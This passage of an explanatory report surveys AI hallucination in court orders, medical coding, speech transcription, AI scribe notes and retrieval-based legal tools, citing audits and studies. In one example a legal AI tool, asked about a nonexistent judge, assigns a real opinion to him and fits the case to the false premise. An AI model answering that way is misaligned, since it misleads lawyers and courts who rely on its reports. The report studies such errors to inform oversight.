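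On May 5, 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order and suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. Law & Crime reports that the court sent the case back for a new order, which neither side's lawyers may prepare. The court did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial. The justices also urged trial judges to review proposed orders keeping in mind that the drafters may have used AI (Scarcella, 2026).

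Under the ISO standard for records, the trial court's order was authentic because the court had issued it, but unreliable because its account of the law was false. A digital signature or message digest would not have revealed the problem, because the invented cases were already in the document when the judge signed it.

Charlotin's database includes a few similar incidents from elsewhere. One January entry is an order from Andhra Pradesh, India, with four invented cases, and it lists a judge as the person who used AI. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities, which the database lists as four cases and one scholarly work.

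Another Indian entry is only an allegation. An insolvency tribunal in Mumbai cited several Supreme Court judgments when it opened proceedings against Essel Infraprojects. Lawyers for a suspended director of the company told the Supreme Court that they could verify only two of the judgments. The court treated the matter as one of integrity and asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations. The case was still open when Charlotin recorded it in May 2026.

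Deleting an invented citation can leave the invented law in the filing. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers removed fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup. The financial consequences totaled $110,204.38, the largest figure for any US lawyer in the database.

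## Audits of medical codes, transcripts and patient notes

Official bodies publish diagnosis codes and drug labels, as they do statutes, and a model may have trained on them. A patient's chart is private and unique, so a general model has nothing to recall. It can only transcribe what people say during a visit or summarise documents in its context. If nobody keeps the recording, an error in a chart can also be harder to find than an invented court case, because there is no official source to check it against.

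### Recalling diagnosis and procedure codes

Hospitals use codes to record diagnoses and bill for procedures. ICD-10, a widely used system for diagnoses, has over 74,260 codes, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. The codes are partly systematic. In the American version, every code that starts with E11 concerns type 2 diabetes, a pattern a model can learn. But nothing in medicine explains why diabetic nephropathy is E11.21 and diabetic chronic kidney disease is E11.22, so the model has to memorize the last digits. Codes also change, as in October 2020, when three longer codes replaced N18.3, the single American code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease.

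In a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, Soroush and colleagues gave models the descriptions of medical codes and asked for the codes. They used more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, according to MedTech Intelligence. GPT-4 did best, with exact-match rates that Mount Sinai reports as 45.9% for ICD-9-CM, the older American diagnosis codes, 33.9% for ICD-10-CM, which replaced them, and 49.8% for CPT, a set of procedure codes. Searching the official tables would have given the correct code for nearly every description.

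Models did better on frequently used codes, short codes and codes with short descriptions, which fits the theory of exposure. Many of the wrong codes they gave were close in meaning to the right one, but some did not exist. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, tested the reverse task, naming the condition a code stands for, and found that models struggled with it too.

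By contrast, *AI integration in nephrology* reports that ChatGPT 4.0 chose the right ICD-10 code 99% of the time in two rounds of testing. Both findings can be right, because a single specialty uses a small set of codes and repeats the common ones constantly. As with famous provisions, success with these codes is little evidence about the rest. All these results come from models now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how many codes the best models of 2026 can recall.

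A model that can look codes up has to select the right one rather than recall it. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025; journal version by de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models by having each pick from a list of results from a search engine for medical codes. Twenty-eight models reached an F1 score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ten exceeded 0.85. Most models invented almost no codes. The remaining errors were mainly wrong choices among real codes, which a program that checks whether a code exists cannot catch. The test used the International Classification of Primary Care, which is much smaller than ICD-10.

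Human coders also make mistakes, with reported error rates of up to 20%. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4's results, because human coders must work out the diagnosis from a whole chart, while Soroush and colleagues gave the models the description.

### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, can add sentences that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through the model in the spring of 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it.

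To find invented text, the researchers ran the same recordings through the model twice, a few days or weeks apart. They looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the person had said, then checked these by hand. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The method misses any invented text that was the same both times, so the count is probably too low.

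The researchers confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship or health condition. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce invented text. This matters for medical visits, which include silences, for example while a doctor examines the patient.

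By December 2023, OpenAI had updated Whisper, and its transcripts of only 12 of the 187 recordings still contained invented text. Transcripts of the same recordings by services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies contained none. But the researchers had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether the other services fail on different recordings.

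Newer tests use recordings that contain no speech, so any text in the transcript is invented. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four speech models other than Whisper wrote text for 25% to 36% of such files, while a model trained to recognise uncertain signals did so for 4.5%. For Whisper large-v3, a later version, the rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3%, but Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% on their own set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. These rates do not apply to ordinary conversation, which contains speech most of the time.

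The standard measure of transcription quality can hide inventions. *Word error rate* is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

where $S$, $I$ and $D$ are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and $N$ is the number of words the person spoke. If a transcript of a 1,000-word visit is perfect except for an invented ten-word sentence about a penicillin allergy, its error rate is 1%. Ten misspelt filler words would give the same score. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, therefore recommend reporting a separate rate for inventions. They also found that all six services they tested had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia, although the transcripts date from October 2023.

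### Inventions and omissions in notes

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. It usually transcribes the conversation and then has a language model summarise it, so errors can occur at either step. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied the second step. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Each note was assigned to two doctors, who compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

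Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained an invention. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes left out 1,712 (3.45%) that the doctors considered clinically relevant. The doctors rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because omissions were much more common, major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84.

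About 30% of the inventions were negations, in which the note contradicted something said in the consultation. A reader who has only the note cannot tell that the patient said the opposite.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with different instructions and methods, so it does not describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with four when it followed similar instructions without the extra step. Of the two best sets of instructions, one produced one major invention and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-taking software, and they used only one model.

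Later studies used real visits or other kinds of records. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as audio to document simulated medication histories.

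| Study | What reviewers checked | Inventions or false entries | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 note sentences and 49,590 transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts | 11.5% of drafts | 18% of drafts |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2,160 data points | 1.7% of data points | 0.5% of data points |

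The rates in the first two rows look far apart mainly because they use different units. The notes in the first study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the share of notes with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 35\%$$

This is three times the rate at Davis. The Davis scribe may have been better, but the physicians there also checked its drafts less thoroughly. They rated the drafts for their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, and had no transcript for comparison, so they probably missed some errors.

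At Davis, one draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan, and another wrongly said the patient had diabetes. The scribe with vision recorded "no known allergies" for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Of the 356 Davis drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated as a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected.

Published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on such summaries. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models that summarised reports of stroke treatment had rates of 23% to 25%. The most common invention was the wrong side for a blood vessel, a single-word error.

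### Comparison with clinicians' notes

Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. When their own clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts the model used, the notes contained slightly more inventions than the model's but fewer omissions. However, doctors don't usually write notes from a transcript of someone else's consultation, and they might do better with their own patients.

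According to UW Medicine (2026), researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration made a larger comparison, giving recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Six reviewers scored each note without knowing who or what had written it (NEJM Clinician). The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality, including accuracy and thoroughness, according to The Hospitalist. The table shows scores for two of these visits, reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), beside results from two other studies, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* and *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*.

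| Notes | Measure | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans study, back pain with background noise | Quality, out of 50 | 20.3 | 43.8 |
| Veterans study, chest pain with masks | Quality, out of 50 | 34.8 | 42.2 |
| Outpatient clinic, 18 pairs of notes | Quality, out of 40 | 37.1 | 34.6 |
| Outpatient clinic, 18 pairs of notes | Accuracy, out of 5 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| Emergency handoff notes | Correctness, out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |

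In the outpatient study, the AI notes did better overall because reviewers found them more thorough and better organised, but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy. With only 18 pairs, the difference of 0.16 could easily be chance, though it is in the same direction as the other studies' results. It is also a reason to keep accuracy separate from overall quality, since a well-organised note can give readers more confidence in a false entry.

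The very low score with background noise is consistent with the tests of speech models. It may be due more to the microphone and the transcription step than to the language model that wrote the note.

### Ontario's audit of AI scribes

The most detailed official audit comes from Canada. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors and other health professionals. As part of the approval process, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments:

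| Error in the test notes | Approved scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

One invented statement was that the doctor had found no masses, although nobody in the recording discussed masses. A later doctor could take it as evidence that someone had examined the patient and ruled out a tumour.

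These figures are the number of scribes that made an error, not the number of errors per note, and two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe fails in practice. The test conditions probably favored the vendors, who ran the recordings on their own premises and so could have processed them several times and submitted the best result. They only had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

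All 20 scribes won approval anyway because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed. The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed with this but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, told reporters that the errors had appeared during testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). This defence depends on doctors reading the drafts carefully. Under the province's guidelines, they were supposed to do so, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

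In the Davis trial, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data completely unchanged, which gives some idea of how thorough such reviews are. If serious errors were as common in these notes as in the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the chart unedited with a serious error. That figure could be too high if physicians left drafts unchanged because they were correct, but the share of all notes with a serious error could be higher than 0.8%, because physicians can miss errors in notes they edit.

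In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which is an easy error to catch. Another draft, for a patient who had talked about their cancer treatment, contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The cardiologists had not given this advice, which was outside their specialty. They caught the line before it entered the patient's record, but a hurried reader could miss it because it sounds plausible. None of these studies followed a false entry into a signed chart and on to a patient's treatment, so they cannot show how often that happens or how much harm it does.

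A model that later summarises the chart faithfully will repeat the false diabetes diagnosis. Comparing the summary with the chart will not reveal the error, because both contain it. Such copied errors add to the damage from repeated rewriting.

### Models trained on patient records

Some hospitals and researchers train models directly on patient records, so these models could in principle recall a chart. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested one of them, EHRMamba2, which was trained on a public collection of de-identified hospital records called MIMIC-IV. The training data represents each patient as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, with the time between them, rather than as sentences.

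The researchers gave the model either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and had it generate many continuations. Longer prompts produced continuations closer to the real record, as in the experiments with books. But the closest matches were mostly short sequences of routine laboratory tests with normal results. The model produced rare codes less often than they occur in the training data.

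In a second test, the researchers removed any codes from the prompt that directly revealed sensitive diagnoses, then checked whether the model predicted those diagnoses. They counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. With only the patient's age, the model predicted none. The table gives the results with 50 codes.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Predictions | Correct predictions | Share of affected patients identified |
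|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The model's predictions would be useless as a medical record, because a prescription should not rest on a probable guess. Even in the best case, the model missed almost nine in ten patients with a mental health diagnosis, and more than a quarter of its predictions were wrong. The same predictions are a more serious problem for privacy, because a breach does not require certainty. An insurer or employer who had part of someone's record could go from a 6% chance that the person has a mental health diagnosis to a 72% chance.

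A model can predict a patient's diagnosis correctly by inference, without having memorised the patient. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, a reasonable inference that a doctor might also make. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little other information, which is harder to explain. To distinguish memorisation from inference, the researchers changed only the patient's age. If the prediction vanishes after a small change, the model has probably memorised an individual. In the two examples they show, the prediction persisted across similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

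The results were more worrying when the researchers prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data. Two of these prompts led to codes that strongly indicated a sensitive condition. People with rare diagnoses are also easier to identify, so a leak would do them more harm. In other tests, however, the researchers could not reliably determine whether a given patient was in the training data, and a classifier trained on the model's internal representations predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

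These results cover one model and one collection of records, and a larger model might memorise more. That would increase the privacy risk before it made the model usable as a record. A doctor needs the unusual entries in a chart, such as a rare diagnosis or an unexpected drug reaction, and the model is least likely to reproduce these. When it does produce one, the doctor would still have to open the chart to check whether it belongs to this patient or to similar patients.

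## Trials of systems that look the record up

In *retrieval grounding*, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, a program fetches passages from a collection of sources, such as official records, and a model answers from them. In trials, models that used retrieval reproduced the wording of statutes much more accurately, but their legal analysis improved far less. Models can still misread the source or give an answer learned in training that contradicts it.

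### How retrieval grounding works

Before a system can look anything up, developers build an *index*, a searchable copy of the sources. For their German exam cases, Zubaer and colleagues divided federal and Bavarian law into passages and labeled each with the name of the law and the section number. A search can find only records that are in the index. About 39% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions are state law, so an index of federal law alone would have held only 54% of the provisions needed. Adding Bavarian law raised this to 91%. The index had only the current version of each law, so it could return the wrong text for a question about an earlier date.

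The system turns each question into a *query*. This is hard because users describe events while statutes state rules, often with few words in common. Doctrinal terms of the kind that exam cases raise appear in only 0.39% of the German statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. Zubaer and colleagues had a model rewrite each case as three to five legal concepts or questions, which tripled the share of relevant provisions among the top 50 results. A bad rewrite would send the search to the wrong area of law.

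The software then ranks the passages. Keyword search favours passages that share unusual words with the query. *Embedding* search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, so it can connect different words with similar meanings. Zubaer and colleagues combined the two rankings by giving each passage $d$ the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_1(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2(d)}$$

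where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its positions in the two lists. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317 and beats one that comes first in one and tenth in the other, with 0.0307.

Neither kind of search checks whether a rule applies. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a passage can closely resemble the question but come from the wrong jurisdiction or period. Ranking can also miss the right provision when a question is about a particular one. In *Legal-R1* (2026), Pang, Han and colleagues ran 769 such queries on Chinese law. An embedding search found the right provision for 41% of them, a keyword search for 78%, and their own system for 81%.

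The highest-ranked passages go into the model's context with the question. Too few passages may leave out an exception, while many can include irrelevant ones that make the answer worse. The German reference solutions cite 52 provisions on average, so ten passages could cover at most about 19% of them. The combined search covered 3.5% of the provisions with ten passages and 8.5% with fifty. The best of the more elaborate methods covered 23.9%, also with fifty.

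Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can misread a passage or merge two incorrectly. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool found a real opinion by Judge Brinkema, attributed it to Wilgarten, and then described it in a way that suggested Judge Ellis had written it. The search should have returned nothing, and the model added to the error by fitting the case to the question.

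A request for a statute by number can skip most of these steps. If the user gives the law, section and date, a program can fetch the text directly, as it would fetch a customer's account, and report if the section doesn't exist.

### Commercial legal tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products that search legal databases: Lexis+ AI, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 with no documents to search. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so they could not pick questions afterwards to make the tools look worse.

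Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems. Seventy were about matters that vary between courts or change over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

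The researchers judged whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. The table shows how they would classify five answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Hallucinated, because the source does not support the answer |
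| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated, because the answer is false |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

By this definition, the three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, with Westlaw's tool at nearly twice the rate of the other two. GPT-4 did worse, so retrieval helped, but the products still fell far short of the "hallucination-free" citations that LexisNexis advertised.

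These rates include false statements of law and misused sources, so they do not measure how often the tools invented cases. They also count incomplete answers in the total but not as hallucinations, so a tool can have a fairly low rate mainly because it often fails to answer. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 44% of those from Westlaw's tool were hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions, which is more than 42% of its answers once the incomplete ones are excluded.

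In one answer, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. It cited a different case, which is real and still good law but describes the old test. A lawyer who checked only those two things would have missed the error, because catching it required reading the case and knowing that *Casey* had been overruled.

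The rates should not be applied to ordinary legal research. The researchers wanted realistic questions, but they also designed them to find errors that remain even when a system retrieves sources, and they included topics few lawyers ask about, such as stolen sunlight.

### Newer evidence on legal tools

The more serious objection is that the tools have changed. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study good but outdated, arguing that legal products and general models are both much better now. It harshly criticizes people who still cite the study's headline figures against vendors in 2026, and is just as critical of the claim that retrieval or any other technique has eliminated hallucination.

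The objection is fair about the percentages. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is several generations old, and there is no reason to expect a current product to fail on a third of the same questions. But LLRX gives no new error rates to show how much the products have improved. Its evidence is about marketing. LexisNexis, for instance, changed the title of a 2024 post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" linked citations. One lawyer quoted the original promise to a court in his defence and was fined $3,500. More usefully, Harvey, a legal AI company, published a benchmark of its own hallucination rate in October 2024.

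False quotations can reach a court even when a lawyer uses a legal publisher's AI tool, as the Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Farris* (April 3, 2026) shows. The decision concerns briefs that Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, filed in a criminal appeal. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and generate first drafts. He did not check the drafts well enough, and the main brief misquoted cases and misrepresented what they had decided. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) adds that some quotations did not appear in any legal authority. The court removed Howe from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

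Unlike most such decisions, *Farris* names the product, CoCounsel. EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* quotes passages from the decision, including Howe's explanation that he had never used it "in this way for a Court of Appeals brief" and was otherwise unfamiliar with it. The court warns about the "potential pitfalls" of new technology in general.

This makes *Farris* better evidence about supervision than about CoCounsel. Drafting a brief from uploaded documents is a different task from answering a research question. We also can't tell from false quotations in a finished brief whether the search missed the cases or the model misquoted passages it had been given, and we can't calculate an error rate from one appeal.

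### Answers with and without the statute

Comparing how the same kind of model answers with and without the text of the law gives better evidence of what retrieval adds. Pang and colleagues included 500 questions asking for the original text of Chinese legal provisions. Adding retrieval and a second ranking step raised the score on 364 of them, or 73%.

Two of their examples match errors that models make when they answer from memory. When asked for Article 14 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, a model without retrieval gave an older version that lacked the clause protecting personal information. When asked for Article 36 of the law on sole proprietorships, it gave the content of Article 32. With retrieval, the system got both right. The count of 364 does not show how many answers became word-perfect or how many of the other 136 got worse.

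In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined quotations. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions about Canadian federal law, always supplying the text of the act. They then tested the original model and the new one, CLeAR-4B, on 195 questions about acts that were not in this training. A program searched the act for every quotation in the answers, allowing for changes in formatting and for quotations assembled from separate parts of the text.

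| Model | Act supplied | Quotations | Untraceable quotations | Relevant sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLeAR-4B | Yes | 344 | 19.5% | 78.1% |
| CLeAR-4B | No | 273 | 83.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57 | 21.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 184 | 96.7% | 9.8% |

When CLeAR-4B was not given the text of the act, more than four in five of its quotations were untraceable. The extra training had taught it to write like a lawyer quoting statute, and it kept doing so without a source. Its answers were also more fluent than the original model's, which were often incomplete or malformed and therefore easier to distrust.

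Supplying the act did not solve the problem completely, since 19.5% of the quotations still could not be traced. Some of these may be harmless, because the program checked every quoted phrase, including any that a model took from the question. Larger models would probably copy more accurately. But the researchers put the relevant text directly into the context, so the figure includes no search errors. A full retrieval system would sometimes give the model the wrong act.

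### Exam essays with the law supplied

Zubaer and colleagues tested how much the text of the law helps a model write a full legal opinion. They gave seven open models the facts of 81 practice exam cases, first without any law and then with the results of eight retrieval methods. In a final condition, called the *oracle*, the models received the full text of every provision that the reference solution cites and the index contained. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the solution in advance, but it shows how much the models could gain from a far better search.

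Three AI models graded each essay against the reference solution on a scale of 0 to 100, and the essay's score was the median of the three grades. The table shows average scores. Its third column gives each tested model's best result from the eight retrieval methods, which slightly overstates how well retrieval works because a user would not know in advance which method to choose.

| Model | No law supplied | Best retrieval method | Oracle |
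|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

The oracle, which supplied the text of the provisions, added only 2 to 6 points. The improvement came from the wording, because a list of the provisions' names alone made almost no difference to the three models tested that way. Even with the text, every model cited fewer than half of the provisions in the reference solutions, and the weaker models still scored below the stronger ones.

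By contrast, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.1 without being given any law. Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in these cases is applying the law rather than obtaining it.

That conclusion seems right for the seven models, but Zubaer and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash with retrieval. A stronger model might use the same provisions better, or it might gain nothing because it already learned them in training. The instructions also differed slightly with and without retrieval, and no human examiner graded the essays.

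The models that recite provisions best also tend to write the best essays. This may be because a model trained on many copies of a provision has probably also trained on judgments, textbooks and exam solutions that apply it. An earlier study of German employment contracts, which Zubaer and colleagues cite, also suggests this. In that study, supplying full legal texts helped only moderately, while condensed guidance on how to examine a clause helped more. However, Zubaer and colleagues found no significant improvement when they supplied short summaries of court decisions.

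An overlap score on a statute and a grade on a legal opinion therefore measure different things, and retrieval affects them differently. A statute's wording is fixed, so a system that finds the right version has everything it needs to reproduce it. Writing an opinion also requires noticing which issues the facts raise and knowing how courts have read the rules, much of which is not in any statute.

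### When memory and the source disagree

If a model has memorised an old deadline of 14 days and the supplied statute gives 30, its answer depends on which source influences its probabilities more. Researchers call this *memory-context conflict*. They usually study it by giving a model a false statement and checking whether it abandons a correct answer. But a model given an up-to-date official text would be right to follow it.

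*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions about simple facts, such as who directed a film. In one condition, each model saw a sentence with a wrong answer and then the question. In another, it first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a separate test of 100 questions, the instructions stated whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the answer in the text.

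| Model | Text first | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction had the largest effect, and models told to answer only from the document always did so. The order of the question and the document also mattered. If a user asks for a deadline, gets an answer from memory and then pastes in the statute, the model is more likely to keep its first answer. Starting a new conversation with the statute would be safer.

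Models were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the text's answer for 95% of the least-known subjects but only 71% of the best-known ones. If the same holds for statutes, models would be most likely to keep the old wording when a famous provision has recently been amended, even though they generally recite famous provisions best.

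Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found much less consistent behaviour in 31 open models. They gave the models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text, which suggests that a whole section of a statute would influence a model more than an isolated sentence. Small changes in the question could matter even more. In Qwen3-14B, asking a direct question instead of having the model complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

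These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect compliance in the previous study, but the tests differ. Fouilhé and colleagues included many small or older models, as well as base models with no chat training, and did not tell the models to rely on the document. Neither study used amended statutes, where the old and new versions of a provision often both look plausible, unlike the claim that London is the capital of Poland.

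Telling a model always to trust the document has a cost when the document is wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, analyse this with a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. If a share $\pi$ of the supplied texts is right, any fixed rule for choosing between text and memory has the expected score

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is the rule's score when the text is right and $S(0)$ its score when the text is wrong. In their tests with one Qwen model, methods that mostly followed the text scored between 64 and 72 per 100 questions with correct texts, but between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. Suppose a method scores 70 and −70. If all the texts are right, it keeps its 70 points. If one text in five is wrong, its score falls to 42, and if half are wrong, it falls to zero.

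A high share of the texts retrieved from an official database should be right, so following the text is usually the best rule. But the search can return a genuine text that is wrong for the question, such as a neighbouring section or a version not yet in force, so the share depends on the search as well as the database. Pham Van and Tran also found that the strength of the disagreement between the retrieved text and the model's memory did not show which was right. A conflict could usefully prompt a user to check the date and section number, but it could not by itself establish which was right.

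### Looking up and knowing the field

Some researchers conclude that models should learn to look up the law instead of remembering it. Pang and colleagues trained part of their system this way. Their main model decides whether to search for statutes, search for court decisions or stop, and another model writes the answer. During the first stage of training, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

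where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for retrieved law and 1 for everything else. The model gets no credit for predicting the text of a statute. It learns to search for the statute and use it, so that developers can replace an amended law in the index without retraining the model.

The results partly support this approach. On two sets of Chinese legal tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 27.9 out of 100 without retrieval and 55.9 with an ordinary retrieval system. The full Legal-R1 system, which uses a model of the same size, reached 60.3 but used about twice as many tokens as ordinary retrieval. Cohen and Lechtenbörger's models, which held fewer facts about particular people and places, also made better use of imperfect documents.

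However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model about 35 times larger, scored 66.5 on the same tasks without looking anything up. It was also one of the graders, which may have helped it, but it still beat Legal-R1 on the benchmarks' own scoring. This result and the German essays support the opposing view that a model needs background knowledge of a field to use its records well. One reason, according to Magesh and colleagues, is that lawyers write for other lawyers and leave out the background their readers share. A model without that background can have the right page and still miss its significance.

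A model's knowledge of the field also helps with the search. In one of the German tests, a model listed provisions as relevant and a program fetched their text by section number, so the model did not need to recall their content. This method found 9.0% of the provisions in the reference solutions, compared with 3.5% for the combined keyword and embedding search with ten passages.

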